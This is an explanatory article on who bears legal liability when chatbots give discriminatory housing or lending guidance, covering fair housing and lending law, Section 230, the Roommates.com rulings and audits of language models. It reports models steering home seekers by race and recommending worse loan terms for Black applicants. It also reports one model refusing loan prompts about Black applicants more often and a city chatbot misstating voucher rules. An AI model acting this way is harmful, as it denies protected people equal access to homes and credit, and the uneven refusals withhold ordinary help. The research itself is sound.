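# Platform liability when conversational AI gives discriminatory housing or lending guidance

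## The question, the laws and five test cases

Platform liability is a company's legal responsibility for what its online service shows people. Conversational AI writes a new reply to each person's question, and some of those questions are about where to live or whether to apply for a loan. American law has banned discrimination in housing since 1968 and in lending since 1974. Since 1996 it has also shielded online services from many lawsuits over material that other people supply. Congress wrote all three statutes before chatbots of this kind existed, and they leave it unclear whether liability for a discriminatory reply would fall on the company that trained the model, the company that offers it to the public, or the landlord or lender that uses it in business.

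People already ask general-purpose assistants where to live. JoAnne Kim, who was living in Mexico, asked ChatGPT for a quiet, walkable, dog-friendly place in Pennsylvania with good transit. It suggested Ardmore, Bryn Mawr and Chestnut Hill, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026), and she and her husband moved to Ardmore that August. Another couple, new to the region, had Anthropic's assistant Claude compare Philadelphia suburbs with towns they knew around Minneapolis. Neither story involves discrimination, but in both, software turned a description of a way of life into a short list of places. When human agents do this, their work has long been subject to fair housing law. Michael Akinwumi, chief AI officer of the National Fair Housing Alliance, made the comparison in a webinar reported in Larsen's *The Fair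 Housing Question* (2026), saying that the law regulates an agent's discretion in translating a preference into a place. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that some models recommended different zip codes when only the user's stated race changed.

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. Since June 2026, US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro have been able to link their bank and other financial accounts, so that answers draw on their actual balances, debts and spending. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT combines a user's finances with data on the Chicago housing market to make a five-year plan for buying a home. OpenAI also describes a future in which a user could get a credit card recommendation, see the estimated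 odds of approval and apply, all inside ChatGPT. It says the service does not replace professional financial advice.

Listing services and loan marketplaces now also reach users through chatbots. Zillow launched an app inside ChatGPT in October 2025 (Zillow, 2025), and Redfin had one by February 2026, according to *Redfin Extends AI-Powered Home Search Into ChatGPT* (Peck, 2026). A user who starts a request with the word "Zillow" gets real listings with photos, maps and prices, then clicks through to Zillow's site to book a tour, reach an agent or look into financing. LendingTree, a loan marketplace, followed in August 2026, when PYMNTS published *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace* (2026). Its users enter a credit score, a state and a loan amount to learn how each affects mortgage rates. *LendingTree tests ChatGPT as a new channel for mortgage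 customer acquisition* (EMARKETER) explains that they get no quote from a particular lender until they click through to LendingTree's site. *Lenders launch AI plugins as buyers become more trusting* (McNamara, 2026) reports that United Wholesale Mortgage went a step closer to the transaction with a plug-in that puts borrowers in touch with independent mortgage brokers.

Rental sites have also built their own assistants. CoStar Group (2026) launched Apartments.com Ai in June 2026 and billed it as a "trusted rental advisor" that learns from its exchanges with renters. RentCafe introduced an assistant called Ren in 15 cities in April 2026. Users of the Apartments.com chatbot request 144% more tours, according to the company's own figures, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Renters who use the chatbot may already be keener, but if the chatbot causes even part of the increase, it influences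 which homes people visit.

Landlords and lenders are the last group. *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) found property companies on the San Francisco Peninsula using chatbots to handle inquiries and schedule tours, and *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports on landlords who use them to deal with existing tenants. EliseAI, which sells leasing assistants, says its platform serves roughly one in six US apartments, a figure repeated in *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Among lenders, Newrez, one of the ten largest US mortgage originators, put an assistant named Rezi inside ChatGPT in May 2026. Rezi answers from Newrez's underwriting guidelines, so borrowers can get a sense of what they may qualify for before they speak to a loan officer, according to *Newrez Launches AI Mortgage Assistant In ChatGPT With Underwriting-Based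 Guidance* (National Mortgage Professional, 2026).

### The three statutes

The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 prohibits discrimination in housing. Since 1988 it has protected seven characteristics: race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status, which mainly means having children under 18 at home. Its central section, *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* in the U.S. Code, forbids refusing to sell or rent a home to someone, refusing to negotiate, or otherwise making the home unavailable because of such a characteristic. Other provisions cover the terms of a sale or lease, advertisements and other statements about a home for sale or rent, and home loans.

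The Act covers steering, which means directing people toward or away from homes or neighborhoods because of a protected characteristic. For example, an agent might show a Black buyer houses in mostly Black areas and show a white buyer with the same budget houses somewhere else. Each buyer may leave satisfied, unaware that the other saw different houses, so fair housing groups look for steering with paired tests. In these tests, two people with matching finances and requests, who differ only in the protected characteristic, approach the same agent and compare what they hear.

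The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B, a federal rule, sets out the detailed requirements. A mortgage can fall under both ECOA and the FHA. Like the FHA, ECOA covers race, color, religion, national origin and sex, but it also covers marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. It does not cover disability or familial status, which the FHA does. Regulation B also addresses discouragement, meaning statements by a creditor that would, on a prohibited basis, deter a reasonable person from applying.

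Lawyers divide discrimination claims into two kinds. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord turns a family away because it has children. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a policy that is neutral on its face, such as a limit of one person per bedroom, which would exclude many families with children. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the FHA in 2015. Samad and colleagues point out that the same software can raise both kinds of claim, because it may use race or a stand-in for race directly and may also produce unequal results when neither is among its inputs.

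The FHA and ECOA give people grounds to sue, but Section 230 can stop a suit before a court considers whether anyone discriminated. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. Section 230 typically protects a website sued over something a user posted, but it covers a broad range of online services. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. A service loses the protection if it helped to create the content or, under the test many courts use, contributed materially to what made it unlawful.

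It is hard to say who provided the information in a chatbot's answer. Charlie Marshall, a leasing associate for the company that manages Kim's new building, spent time working out when ChatGPT mentioned his company's properties. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an old post by a Reddit user who had liked living in that building was "apparently gold for ChatGPT". A single sentence recommending the building might therefore reflect the Reddit user's post, Marshall's rewritten website, the renter's prompt and OpenAI's training of the model.

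### Developer, platform and deployer

Three roles matter for liability, and one company can hold more than one of them. The developer trains the model. The platform offers the conversational service to the public. The deployer is a landlord, broker or lender that uses a chatbot in its own business. OpenAI is both developer and platform when someone asks ChatGPT about neighborhoods. When a borrower consults Rezi, OpenAI still holds both roles, and Newrez, whose lending rules underlie the answers, is the deployer. A landlord that rents a leasing assistant from a software vendor is also a deployer, and the vendor may have built the product on a model that another company trained.

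Zillow's app fits this scheme less neatly because two companies share the platform's role and both helped design the app. OpenAI runs the conversation and Zillow supplies the listings, which Zillow says appear in the same order as on its own site. Zillow also says it worked with OpenAI on the safeguards, which include fair housing instructions for the model, a classifier built to catch fair housing problems, and ongoing bias tests. A Zillow affiliate, Zillow Home Loans, is a mortgage lender.

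Larsen reports that Akinwumi told real estate professionals that the Fair Housing Act holds the people who use AI accountable, not the AI itself, and that an agent's license "does not transfer to the AI vendor". California's Department of Real Estate has likewise warned license holders that they remain responsible for information AI produces, according to SmarterArticles. Both warnings were for professionals, who are deployers, and don't settle whether the vendor or the developer is also liable. When a renter asks ChatGPT directly, there may be no licensed professional involved.

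### Five cases

The five cases below are invented, but each involves a product like one already in use. They differ in who is talking to the chatbot, whether a real home or loan is at stake, and where the discriminatory element comes from.

Case A involves a general assistant and no particular home. A user asks which Chicago neighborhoods would suit a renter with a certain budget and a job downtown, and mentions being Black. The assistant lists five neighborhoods, most of them majority Black. Someone who sends the same message without mentioning race gets a largely different list. The company that trained the model also runs the assistant. It doesn't rent out apartments, and no landlord pays it for placement.

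In case B, a listings company runs an app inside a general assistant that shows real homes. Two users with the same budget ask it for two-bedroom rentals in the same city, and one of them has said something earlier in the conversation that reveals her national origin. Both users can find the same apartments if they scroll far enough, but the buildings at the top of one list are well down the other. By contrast, Zillow says the sort order in its own app matches the one on its website.

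In Case C, a mother of two asks the leasing chatbot on a landlord's website about a vacant two-bedroom in a large apartment building. The chatbot replies that the building is quiet and popular with professionals, suggests that she might be happier in a complex with a playground, and never offers a tour. A man who asks about the same unit and mentions no children gets a choice of three viewing times. The landlord bought the chatbot from a vendor and did not instruct it to discourage families. The FHA's exception for housing for older people does not apply to the building.

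The user in case D wants to buy a house. He has linked his bank accounts to a general assistant, and his address is in a mostly Black part of the city. He has never stated his race. When he asks whether to apply for a standard mortgage, the assistant advises him not to and names several lenders that charge more. The assistant encourages another user, who has the same income, debts and credit score but an address in a mostly white area, to apply to an ordinary bank. The first user takes the advice and never contacts a bank, so no bank turns him down. The assistant's owner lends no money, and the lenders the assistant named did not pay to be mentioned.

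In Case E, the user is the one who wants to discriminate. A landlord asks a general assistant to write an advertisement for an apartment and to include the words "no children". The assistant complies and adds a line about a peaceful, adults-only building. The landlord posts the advertisement on a rental site. This building, too, falls outside the exception for older people's housing.

### What a plaintiff has to establish

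To win against any one of these companies, a plaintiff must overcome each of four obstacles. The same AI answer can lead to different results for different defendants, because a claim against a landlord may fail at a different obstacle than a claim against a model developer.

Immunity usually comes first because a defendant can raise Section 230 at the start of a case. It depends on whether someone else provided the harmful part of the answer. In case E, the landlord supplied the words "no children", but the model supplied the line about an adults-only building. In case A, the model produced the list of neighborhoods after the user supplied her race. The Congressional Research Service notes that a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still prove the underlying claim.

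That claim requires a covered act by a covered party. The FHA and ECOA forbid particular acts rather than unfairness in general, and some of their provisions bind only particular kinds of business. It therefore matters that the assistant in case A has no homes to sell or rent and that the one in case D makes no loans. The landlord in case C is a much more familiar defendant.

The plaintiff must next prove discrimination, through either disparate treatment or disparate impact. This is harder with a chatbot than with a human agent, because the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers. One pair of conversations, like the pair in case B, could differ by chance. A plaintiff would want many repetitions, but the company holds most of the records that would show a pattern.

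Finally, someone must be able to sue. That can be a person the law counts as harmed, an organization with an injury of its own, or a public agency with authority to act. The user in case A may never learn that other people got a different list. In case E, the families who lose out have never used the assistant, and some of them will have read the advertisement and not called.

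## What chatbots have been found to say about homes and loans

### Running a paired test on a model

Christensen and Timmins (2018) point out in *Sorting or Steering* that paired tests have uncovered discrimination by real estate agents. Researchers test chatbots in the same way by writing one prompt, changing a single detail about the person, and sending each version many times. The detail may be a stated race, a name common in one racial group, a housing voucher or a neighborhood. When the answers are places, the researchers check census data to see who lives there and how much they earn.

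A model is in some ways easier to test than a human agent, because it can receive identical text each time, with no memory of the previous request, while two human testers never behave in quite the same way. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also switched off the randomness in the models they tested, so that a given prompt always produced the same answer. They compared a model's response to a loan application with its response to the same application with only the applicant's race changed, so any difference could come only from that change.

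Commercial chatbots' answers usually include some random variation, so researchers have to repeat each question and check whether changing details about the person alters the answer more than repetition alone does. This test doesn't establish whether a court would accept the result as proof of discrimination.

### Open questions about where to live

An early test of this kind, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The study's 168,000 prompts were about renting and buying in the ten largest US cities where minorities are the majority, and they varied race, sexuality, gender, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race, and it sent minority home seekers toward neighborhoods that scored lower on an index of opportunity built from census figures such as income, unemployment and poverty. When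 a prompt gave no race, the recommendations looked most like the ones for white people, which Liu and colleagues call "default whiteness".

In June 2026 Samad and colleagues published a similar audit of seven models, covering Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. Each prompt told the model to act as a real estate agent and suggest five zip codes to a homebuyer moving from out of state. It described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or gave no race.

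The prompts came in three levels of detail. The simplest gave only the city and the buyer's race. The next level added one of four sets of preferences, such as a house within budget and no more than 30 minutes' drive from downtown, or a quiet area with good schools and a strong sense of safety and community. At the most detailed level, the model also had to infer the buyer's priorities and use them. Each model answered the nine resulting prompts 20 times for every combination of four identities and four cities, which made 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 in total.

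Samad and colleagues measured steering by counting how often each zip code came up and comparing the counts with the zip codes' racial makeup. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For Black buyers, a positive figure means zip codes with larger Black populations came up more often, and a negative figure means they came up less often. The table gives every statistically significant result for Black buyers.

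| City | Race only | Preferences added | Model also infers priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Grok 0.52 | Claude 0.55, GPT-4o 0.46 | Gemini 0.47, Claude 0.45 |
| Los Angeles | Mistral 0.90, GPT-4o 0.60, Claude 0.57 | Gemini 0.58, Claude 0.42 | Gemini 0.59, Claude 0.36 |
| New York | Llama 0.37 | Mistral 0.39, Claude 0.38 | Claude 0.45 |
| Houston | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.24, Grok −0.41 | None |

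Samad and colleagues report that adding preferences typically increased the number of models that steered, and they conclude that steering arises when a model interprets what a preference means for a particular kind of person. Their full results complicate this conclusion. Seven models, four cities and three racial groups give 84 combinations at each level of detail. Steering was statistically significant in 18 combinations with race alone, 25 with preferences added, and 20 when the model also inferred priorities. But the number in which a model sent buyers toward their own group hardly changed (17, 17 and 16). The whole increase came from models sending buyers away from their own group, mostly Hispanic buyers in Houston and New York. That is also steering, since the buyer's race still affects the choice of places, but it isn't the pattern most people have in mind. About four results in 84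 would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, so chance could explain some of the individual figures but not all of them.

Houston was the exception for Black buyers. Once the prompts included preferences, no model sent them toward Black areas, and two sent them away from those areas. At the most detailed level, some models sent Black and Hispanic buyers toward mostly white zip codes. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link between race and neighborhood in Houston, but they did not test this. A company that tests its chatbot in Chicago can't assume the result will hold in Houston.

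One weakness of the correlations is that Samad and colleagues calculated each one independently, so a model that recommended mostly white zip codes to everyone would appear to steer white buyers. Their maps of Chicago are better evidence because they compare buyers who made the same request. When a family wanted good schools, parks and a sense of community, GPT-4o and Claude recommended mostly Black zip codes on the South Side to Black buyers, and many of those zip codes scored low on opportunity. The models recommended mainly the North Side to white and Hispanic buyers and to buyers of no stated race.

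This resembles case A, in which a Black renter gets a list of mostly Black Chicago neighborhoods. But she mentions only a budget and a job downtown, and prompts about budget and commuting rarely produced steering in cities other than Houston. The evidence would fit her case better if she had asked about schools and community.

Samad and colleagues also tested models that are now old (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2), and they call for others to repeat the audit as models change. They turned off internet access, so their results don't cover products that search the web. They also stated the buyer's race outright, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use would more often get it from indirect clues or from memory of earlier conversations.

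The audit is part of a larger project. A December poster by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), where the researchers work, presents tests in which models describe 800 properties with and without racial cues. Those tests are closer than the audit to the advertisement in case E.

### Ranking a fixed list of apartments

Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave newer models (two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) a narrower task and found almost no difference by identity. Lo invented 150 New York renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the model had to pick five of 120 real listings, 40 of which met all the requirements. Lo then repeated the request with a typically white name, a typically Black name, or a mention of a city housing voucher, keeping the listings and their order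 the same.

Lo made 9,945 calls to the models, 6,840 of them to compare identities. That comparison covered the rent and commute of the chosen apartments, whether they met the renter's requirements, and whether the list held a better option. After a correction for the number of tests, 47 of 48 showed no significant difference. In the exception, Claude's picks for voucher holders were $27.60 a month cheaper relative to the best available, which favors the renter. Lo also compared the income, rents and racial makeup of the census tracts where the recommended apartments stood, and none of 105 tests was significant. The answers varied more when the same question was repeated than when the renter's identity changed.

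Lo found a refusal rate of 0.0% for every identity, despite having expected that a mention of a voucher, or a name suggesting race, might make the models withhold information. Lo measured refusals by searching the start of each answer for typical phrases, which could miss subtle hedging, but every usable answer contained five valid listings.

The study could easily have missed small differences. Lo estimates that it would very likely have caught a rent gap of more than $350 a month, but not one of $50. The listings came from roughly the top eighth of the New York market by price. The tracts where the models recommended apartments typically had a median household income near $158,000, compared with about $82,000 for a typical tract in the city, and were also much whiter. The models therefore had fewer poor or mostly minority areas to steer anyone toward. Names suggest social class as well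 as race, but in this study that should have made a difference easier to find.

Lo did find plenty of poor advice, but renters of every identity got it. When GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper OpenAI model, received a plain request, 39% of its picks passed over an apartment on the same list that was cheaper and closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. The better apartment typically cost $900 less a month.

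The findings of Lo and of Samad and colleagues can both be right because the two studies gave the models different tasks. In Samad and colleagues' open-ended test, the model chose where to look, and its associations between people and places could shape that choice. Lo's models could only choose from a list of apartments. Lo hypothesizes that steering may happen when a model decides where to look and disappear when it ranks a fixed list. Other differences between the studies could also explain the results. Samad and colleagues stated race and used older models, while Lo used names and newer models. Lo proposes testing models on the same renters with a fixed list, a searchable index and an open question, which would show how much the task matters.

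If Lo's hypothesis is correct, a general assistant answering an open question, as in case A, is more likely to steer than an app that ranks a supplied set of homes. In case B, the app draws on a listings company's inventory. If the model only reorders the company's search results, Lo's results suggest that the user's national origin would make little difference, and the two users' lists may differ by chance. But a chatbot may also write the search, choosing an area or a price range before any listing appears. If an earlier remark about national origin influences that search, the model is again choosing as freely as it did in the open-ended test. Neither study varied national origin itself, though Samad and colleagues tested Hispanic buyers.

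### Models as mortgage underwriters

Most research on loans has tested models in the role of lender. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). In April 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances, and suggested interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher.

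Bowen and colleagues found that a 61-point rise in credit score increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so describing an applicant as Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering a white applicant's score by 120 points. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the average penalty was equivalent to about 52 points. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, though a few showed no approval gap, including a Llama model that approved nearly everyone. With GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap widened to 13.3 percentage points for applicants with a score of 654.

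Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Its refusals often cited discomfort with making a recommendation when the application mentioned race. Refusals meant to prevent discrimination can therefore result in unequal treatment.

Lenders are unlikely to type an applicant's race into a prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tested indirect clues to race. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.3 percentage points lower for applicants with distinctively Black names than for those with white names, and the interest rates it suggested were 0.10 points higher. Placing applicants in the city with the state's largest Black population share, rather than the smallest, raised the suggested interest rate by 0.06 points but had no significant effect on approval. These gaps are much smaller than those found when race was stated,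 but customer service chatbots routinely have access to names and locations.

When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points, even though the prompt still stated the applicant's race. An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

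Cook and Kazinnik are more skeptical of such instructions. They examined the internal workings of five open models from 2024, found that racial bias appeared to be deeply embedded, and warned that a prompt may hide it without removing it. They propose instead a "control vector", which adjusts the model's internal calculations to counter the influence of race. It cut the average gap in loan terms between Black and white applicants by about a third, and by up to 70% in the worst cases. The method requires access to those calculations, so a lender that rents a closed model from its developer couldn't use it.

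In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that never mentioned the applicant's race. They took real applications from five states that lenders had denied and showed each one to a model twice, changing the census tract but not the applicant's finances. One version kept the applicant's actual tract, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other used a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They ran the resulting 8,373 matched pairs through four small open models.

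Three of the four models denied the minority-tract version of an application significantly more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, 20.6 percentage points, in New York, where it denied about 55% of applications from mostly Hispanic tracts and 34% of the same applications when the tract was mostly white. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in its decisions.

The models gave different reasons for minority and white tracts even when their decisions were the same. Among the New York applications that Mistral denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of those from Hispanic tracts and 7.7% from white tracts. A rejected applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like that. Llama Open Finance, a model adapted for financial work, cited credit history more often for minority tracts in several states, although the prompt contained no credit history.

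Agarwal and colleagues also tested three instructions meant to reduce bias. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighborhood's makeup cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A reminder to comply with ECOA raised the gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points in Qwen2.5 7B. The reminder also made the models' reasons vaguer. Without it, the models gave "other" as a reason significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and racial group. With it, they did so in 35.

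Some of these effects may come from the study's setup. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues also sent every prompt in a format that three of the models had not been trained on, which could have changed how they followed instructions. All four models are far smaller than the ones behind the best-known chatbots. Still, Bowen and colleagues got different results, so a lender can't assume that an anti-bias instruction that worked on one model will work on another. It has to test the instruction on its own system and check the reasons as well as the approval rates.

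### Advice to borrowers

In the mortgage studies the model acts as the underwriter, whereas in case D it advises the borrower, who might follow the advice and never apply. A model that approves fewer loans in Black neighborhoods might also discourage people there from applying, but it might instead tell every user to try an ordinary bank first.

There is much less evidence on advice. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. Across 42 prompt templates, the advice systematically disadvantaged people whose names suggested they were women or members of racial minorities, and it disadvantaged people with names associated with Black women the most. This shows that a name can affect financial advice, but the researchers did not test advice on whether to apply for a loan.

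In a more recent study in the *Journal of Financial Planning*, reported by Quartz (2026), Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda J. Cude asked seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the same questions about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investments. Some of the advice changed when the researchers changed only the race and gender of the head of the household. The study is closer to case D than the underwriting tests are because it tested products that consumers use, but it did not cover borrowing.

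Trade publications have also reported on a mortgage test from Columbia University, which The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* (2026) identifies as MortarBench. Williams (2026), in *AI Pulse*, wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini failed as loan originators and showed "extreme" bias. Bias in a benchmark can mean a general lean toward approval or denial as well as unequal treatment of borrowers, so the reported bias is not necessarily racial discrimination. The test also concerns the work of a mortgage professional, not advice to a consumer.

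None of these studies recreates case D. A direct test would present an assistant with two users who have the same linked accounts and credit score but live in different areas, one mostly Black and one mostly white. Researchers would ask many times whether each user should apply for a mortgage, and record whether the assistant encouraged the user to apply, which lenders it named, and what those lenders charged.

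### Wrong answers to landlords

Some harmful answers do not depend on who is asking. In October 2023 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for business owners. The news organization The Markup reported in March 2024 that the chatbot was telling landlords they did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. New York City law generally forbids landlords to turn tenants away because of a lawful source of income, including vouchers, although the federal Fair Housing Act does not.

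A paired test that changed the landlord's race could have missed this error, because landlords of every race might have received the same wrong answer. The error put voucher holders at risk, and they weren't part of the conversation. Families are in a similar position in case E, where a landlord asks for an ad that excludes children. A tester has to compare the chatbot's answer with the law to catch errors like these. The city kept MyCity online after the report and added warnings that its answers could be wrong. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to scrap it.

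## Section 230 and the Roommates.com decisions

A company that wants Section 230 to end a housing or lending suit must show that subsection (c)(1) covers its case. In March and April 2008, two federal appeals courts applied that subsection to websites where people looked for housing. Craigslist won outright, while Roommates.com lost its protection for most of the disputed features but still won the case in 2012.

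### The sentence and its exceptions

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, contains the liability protection and related definitions. This protection applies only if the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the claim treats the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of some information, and that information comes from "another information content provider".

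Almost any online business meets Section 230's computer-service condition, which covers any service or system that gives multiple users access to a server. The condition also covers makers of tools that filter, choose, analyze or organize content, so a company that offers a chatbot online should easily qualify. Because Section 230 protects users as well as providers, a landlord who puts a vendor's chatbot on its website might also try to invoke it.

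Whether a claim treats the defendant as a publisher depends on what the underlying law forbids. The FHA makes it illegal to "make, print, or publish" a discriminatory housing advertisement, so a suit against a website over a user's ad plainly treats the website as a publisher. Other claims may not. *Revisiting Roommates.com* (Hans, 2021) discusses two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In 2019 the court let Santa Monica make rental platforms check homes against a city registry, because that duty did not require them to edit or monitor the content of listings. In 2021 it let parents sue Snap over a filter that some users thought would reward them for driving faster than 100 miles an hour, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product. A plaintiff who complains of steering rather than an advertisement could try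 a similar argument.

Most disputes are about who provided the information. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing information, so the same information can have two providers. A website that is partly responsible for a post can't claim that the post came entirely from someone else.

Subsection (e) lists the laws that Section 230 does not affect: federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but it overrides inconsistent ones, which can include a state's fair housing law. No civil rights statute is on the list. Hans draws on a history by Jeff Kosseff to explain why. The drafters wanted wording that few people would oppose, and they made exceptions for criminal law and intellectual property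 because they expected opposition from law enforcement and the copyright industry. They do not seem to have expected it from civil rights groups, perhaps because few people in 1996 foresaw what the law would do.

A libel lawsuit, not a housing case, prompted Section 230. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a libelous post because Prodigy had removed other posts for offensiveness and bad taste. A service that never checked its message boards would have been safer. Congress wanted to end that incentive to leave posts unchecked. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects good-faith removal, but courts soon gave (c)(1) a much wider reach. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that America Online was not liable for defamatory posts even though the victim had told the company about them.

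### Roommates.com, feature by feature

Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one, and had about 150,000 active listings. Two California fair housing groups sued in 2003, and a trial judge dismissed their federal claim on the ground that Section 230 barred it. In April 2008, eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit reversed much of that ruling by eight votes to three. Writing for the majority in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, Chief Judge Kozinski (2008) considered the site's features one at a time.

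Before users could search or post, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. (Sexual orientation came into the case through California law.) Section 230 did not protect these questions because the company, not another provider, had written them and the menu of permitted answers. Kozinski observed that a broker may not ask a buyer's race in person, and that asking an unlawful question online does not make it lawful.

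The answers then appeared on each user's profile page. The company had a better argument here because users had picked the answers, and Kozinski agreed that the users were information content providers. But he held that the company was one too, because it required users to answer in order to use the site and supplied the only answers available. He compared it to a broker who tells clients to say whether they are Jewish or find another broker.

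Roommates.com also used the answers to decide which listings each user saw. It did not email a gay man about a room whose owner accepted only straight men, straight women and lesbians. It did not email parents about rooms whose owners had ruled out children, and its search page filtered listings in a similar way. The majority denied Section 230 protection to both the emails and the search page. A broker may not withhold listings from a client for being Black or a parent, and Kozinski saw no reason why Congress would have let a website profit from doing so.

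The sign-up process ended with an empty "Additional Comments" box, where the site suggested that users write a paragraph or two about themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some users wrote openly discriminatory comments, such as "NOT looking for black muslims". Section 230 protected the company from liability for these comments because it published them as written, gave no guidance on what they should contain, and could not have identified the unlawful ones without reading every comment. The fair housing groups argued that, after a series of questions about sex and children, users would see the box as an invitation to state more preferences of that kind. According to Hans, Judge Stephen Reinhardt accepted this argument when a smaller panel heard the case in 2007. In 2008, however, he joined the majority, which found the encouragement too weak to remove the company's protection.

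One civil liberties group had urged roughly this division. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com*, it asked the court to hold the site accountable for its own acts but not for its users' postings.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

To reach these results, Kozinski had to decide what "development" means. In its widest sense, the word would cover almost anything a website does with content, including showing search results, and Section 230 would protect nobody. If it covered only content that a website wrote itself, it would add nothing to "creation", and the words "in part" would be pointless. He chose a meaning between the two, under which a website develops content when it contributes materially to what allegedly makes the content unlawful.

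In his examples, an editor who corrects the spelling in a libelous message keeps the protection because the message was already libelous, but one who deletes the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork loses it because the deletion creates the libel. A dating site may require users to state their race and religion and let them search by both, since people may legally choose dates on those grounds. Roommates.com used similar questions and filters for housing, and the plaintiffs claimed that these were themselves illegal. Section 230 can therefore protect a menu against one kind of claim and not another, which mattered again when fair housing groups challenged Facebook's advertising tools.

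Kozinski contrasted material contribution with providing "neutral tools". Someone who types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine may be discriminating, but the search engine has not contributed to the discrimination. He wrote that Section 230 would protect even a keyword search of the comments on Roommates.com, unless the company did something substantial to promote unlawful searches. He also said courts should decide close cases in the website's favor, because websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

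In *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc* (2008), law professor Eric Goldman complained that the majority used the term "neutral tools" five times without defining it. Judging by the examples, a tool is neutral when the user supplies the unlawful criterion and the tool would work the same way with a lawful one. Later courts extended the idea to algorithms that choose what to show people. The Congressional Research Service reports that some federal appeals courts have protected services whose algorithms promoted harmful content, when the algorithms used objective factors and treated that content much like any other.

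### The dissent

Judge M. Margaret McKeown and two colleagues agreed with Kozinski about the comments box and mostly agreed about the questions themselves. They disagreed with him about the profiles and the filters, and McKeown also objected to the test itself. She argued that immunity matters only when someone may have broken the law, so a court gets the order wrong if it first asks whether a website contributed to something unlawful. No court had yet decided whether Roommates.com had broken any law.

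McKeown also thought that the majority had misread the statute. She argued that a user who picks "gay male" from a menu still supplies that information. If asking about gender makes a website a developer of the answer, then so does asking about location, and millions of websites use menus. Congress had protected software that filters, chooses, analyzes and organizes content, which she thought fairly described what Roommates.com did. She doubted that the majority's reasoning could spare Google, which even in 2008 ranked results, suggested searches and answered questions. She also pointed out that the FHA was already decades old when Congress left it out of the exceptions in subsection (e).

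The two sides even disagreed about how the site worked. Kozinski wrote that users had to state their preferences in a roommate. McKeown wrote that they could skip that part, in which case the site assumed they would accept anyone.

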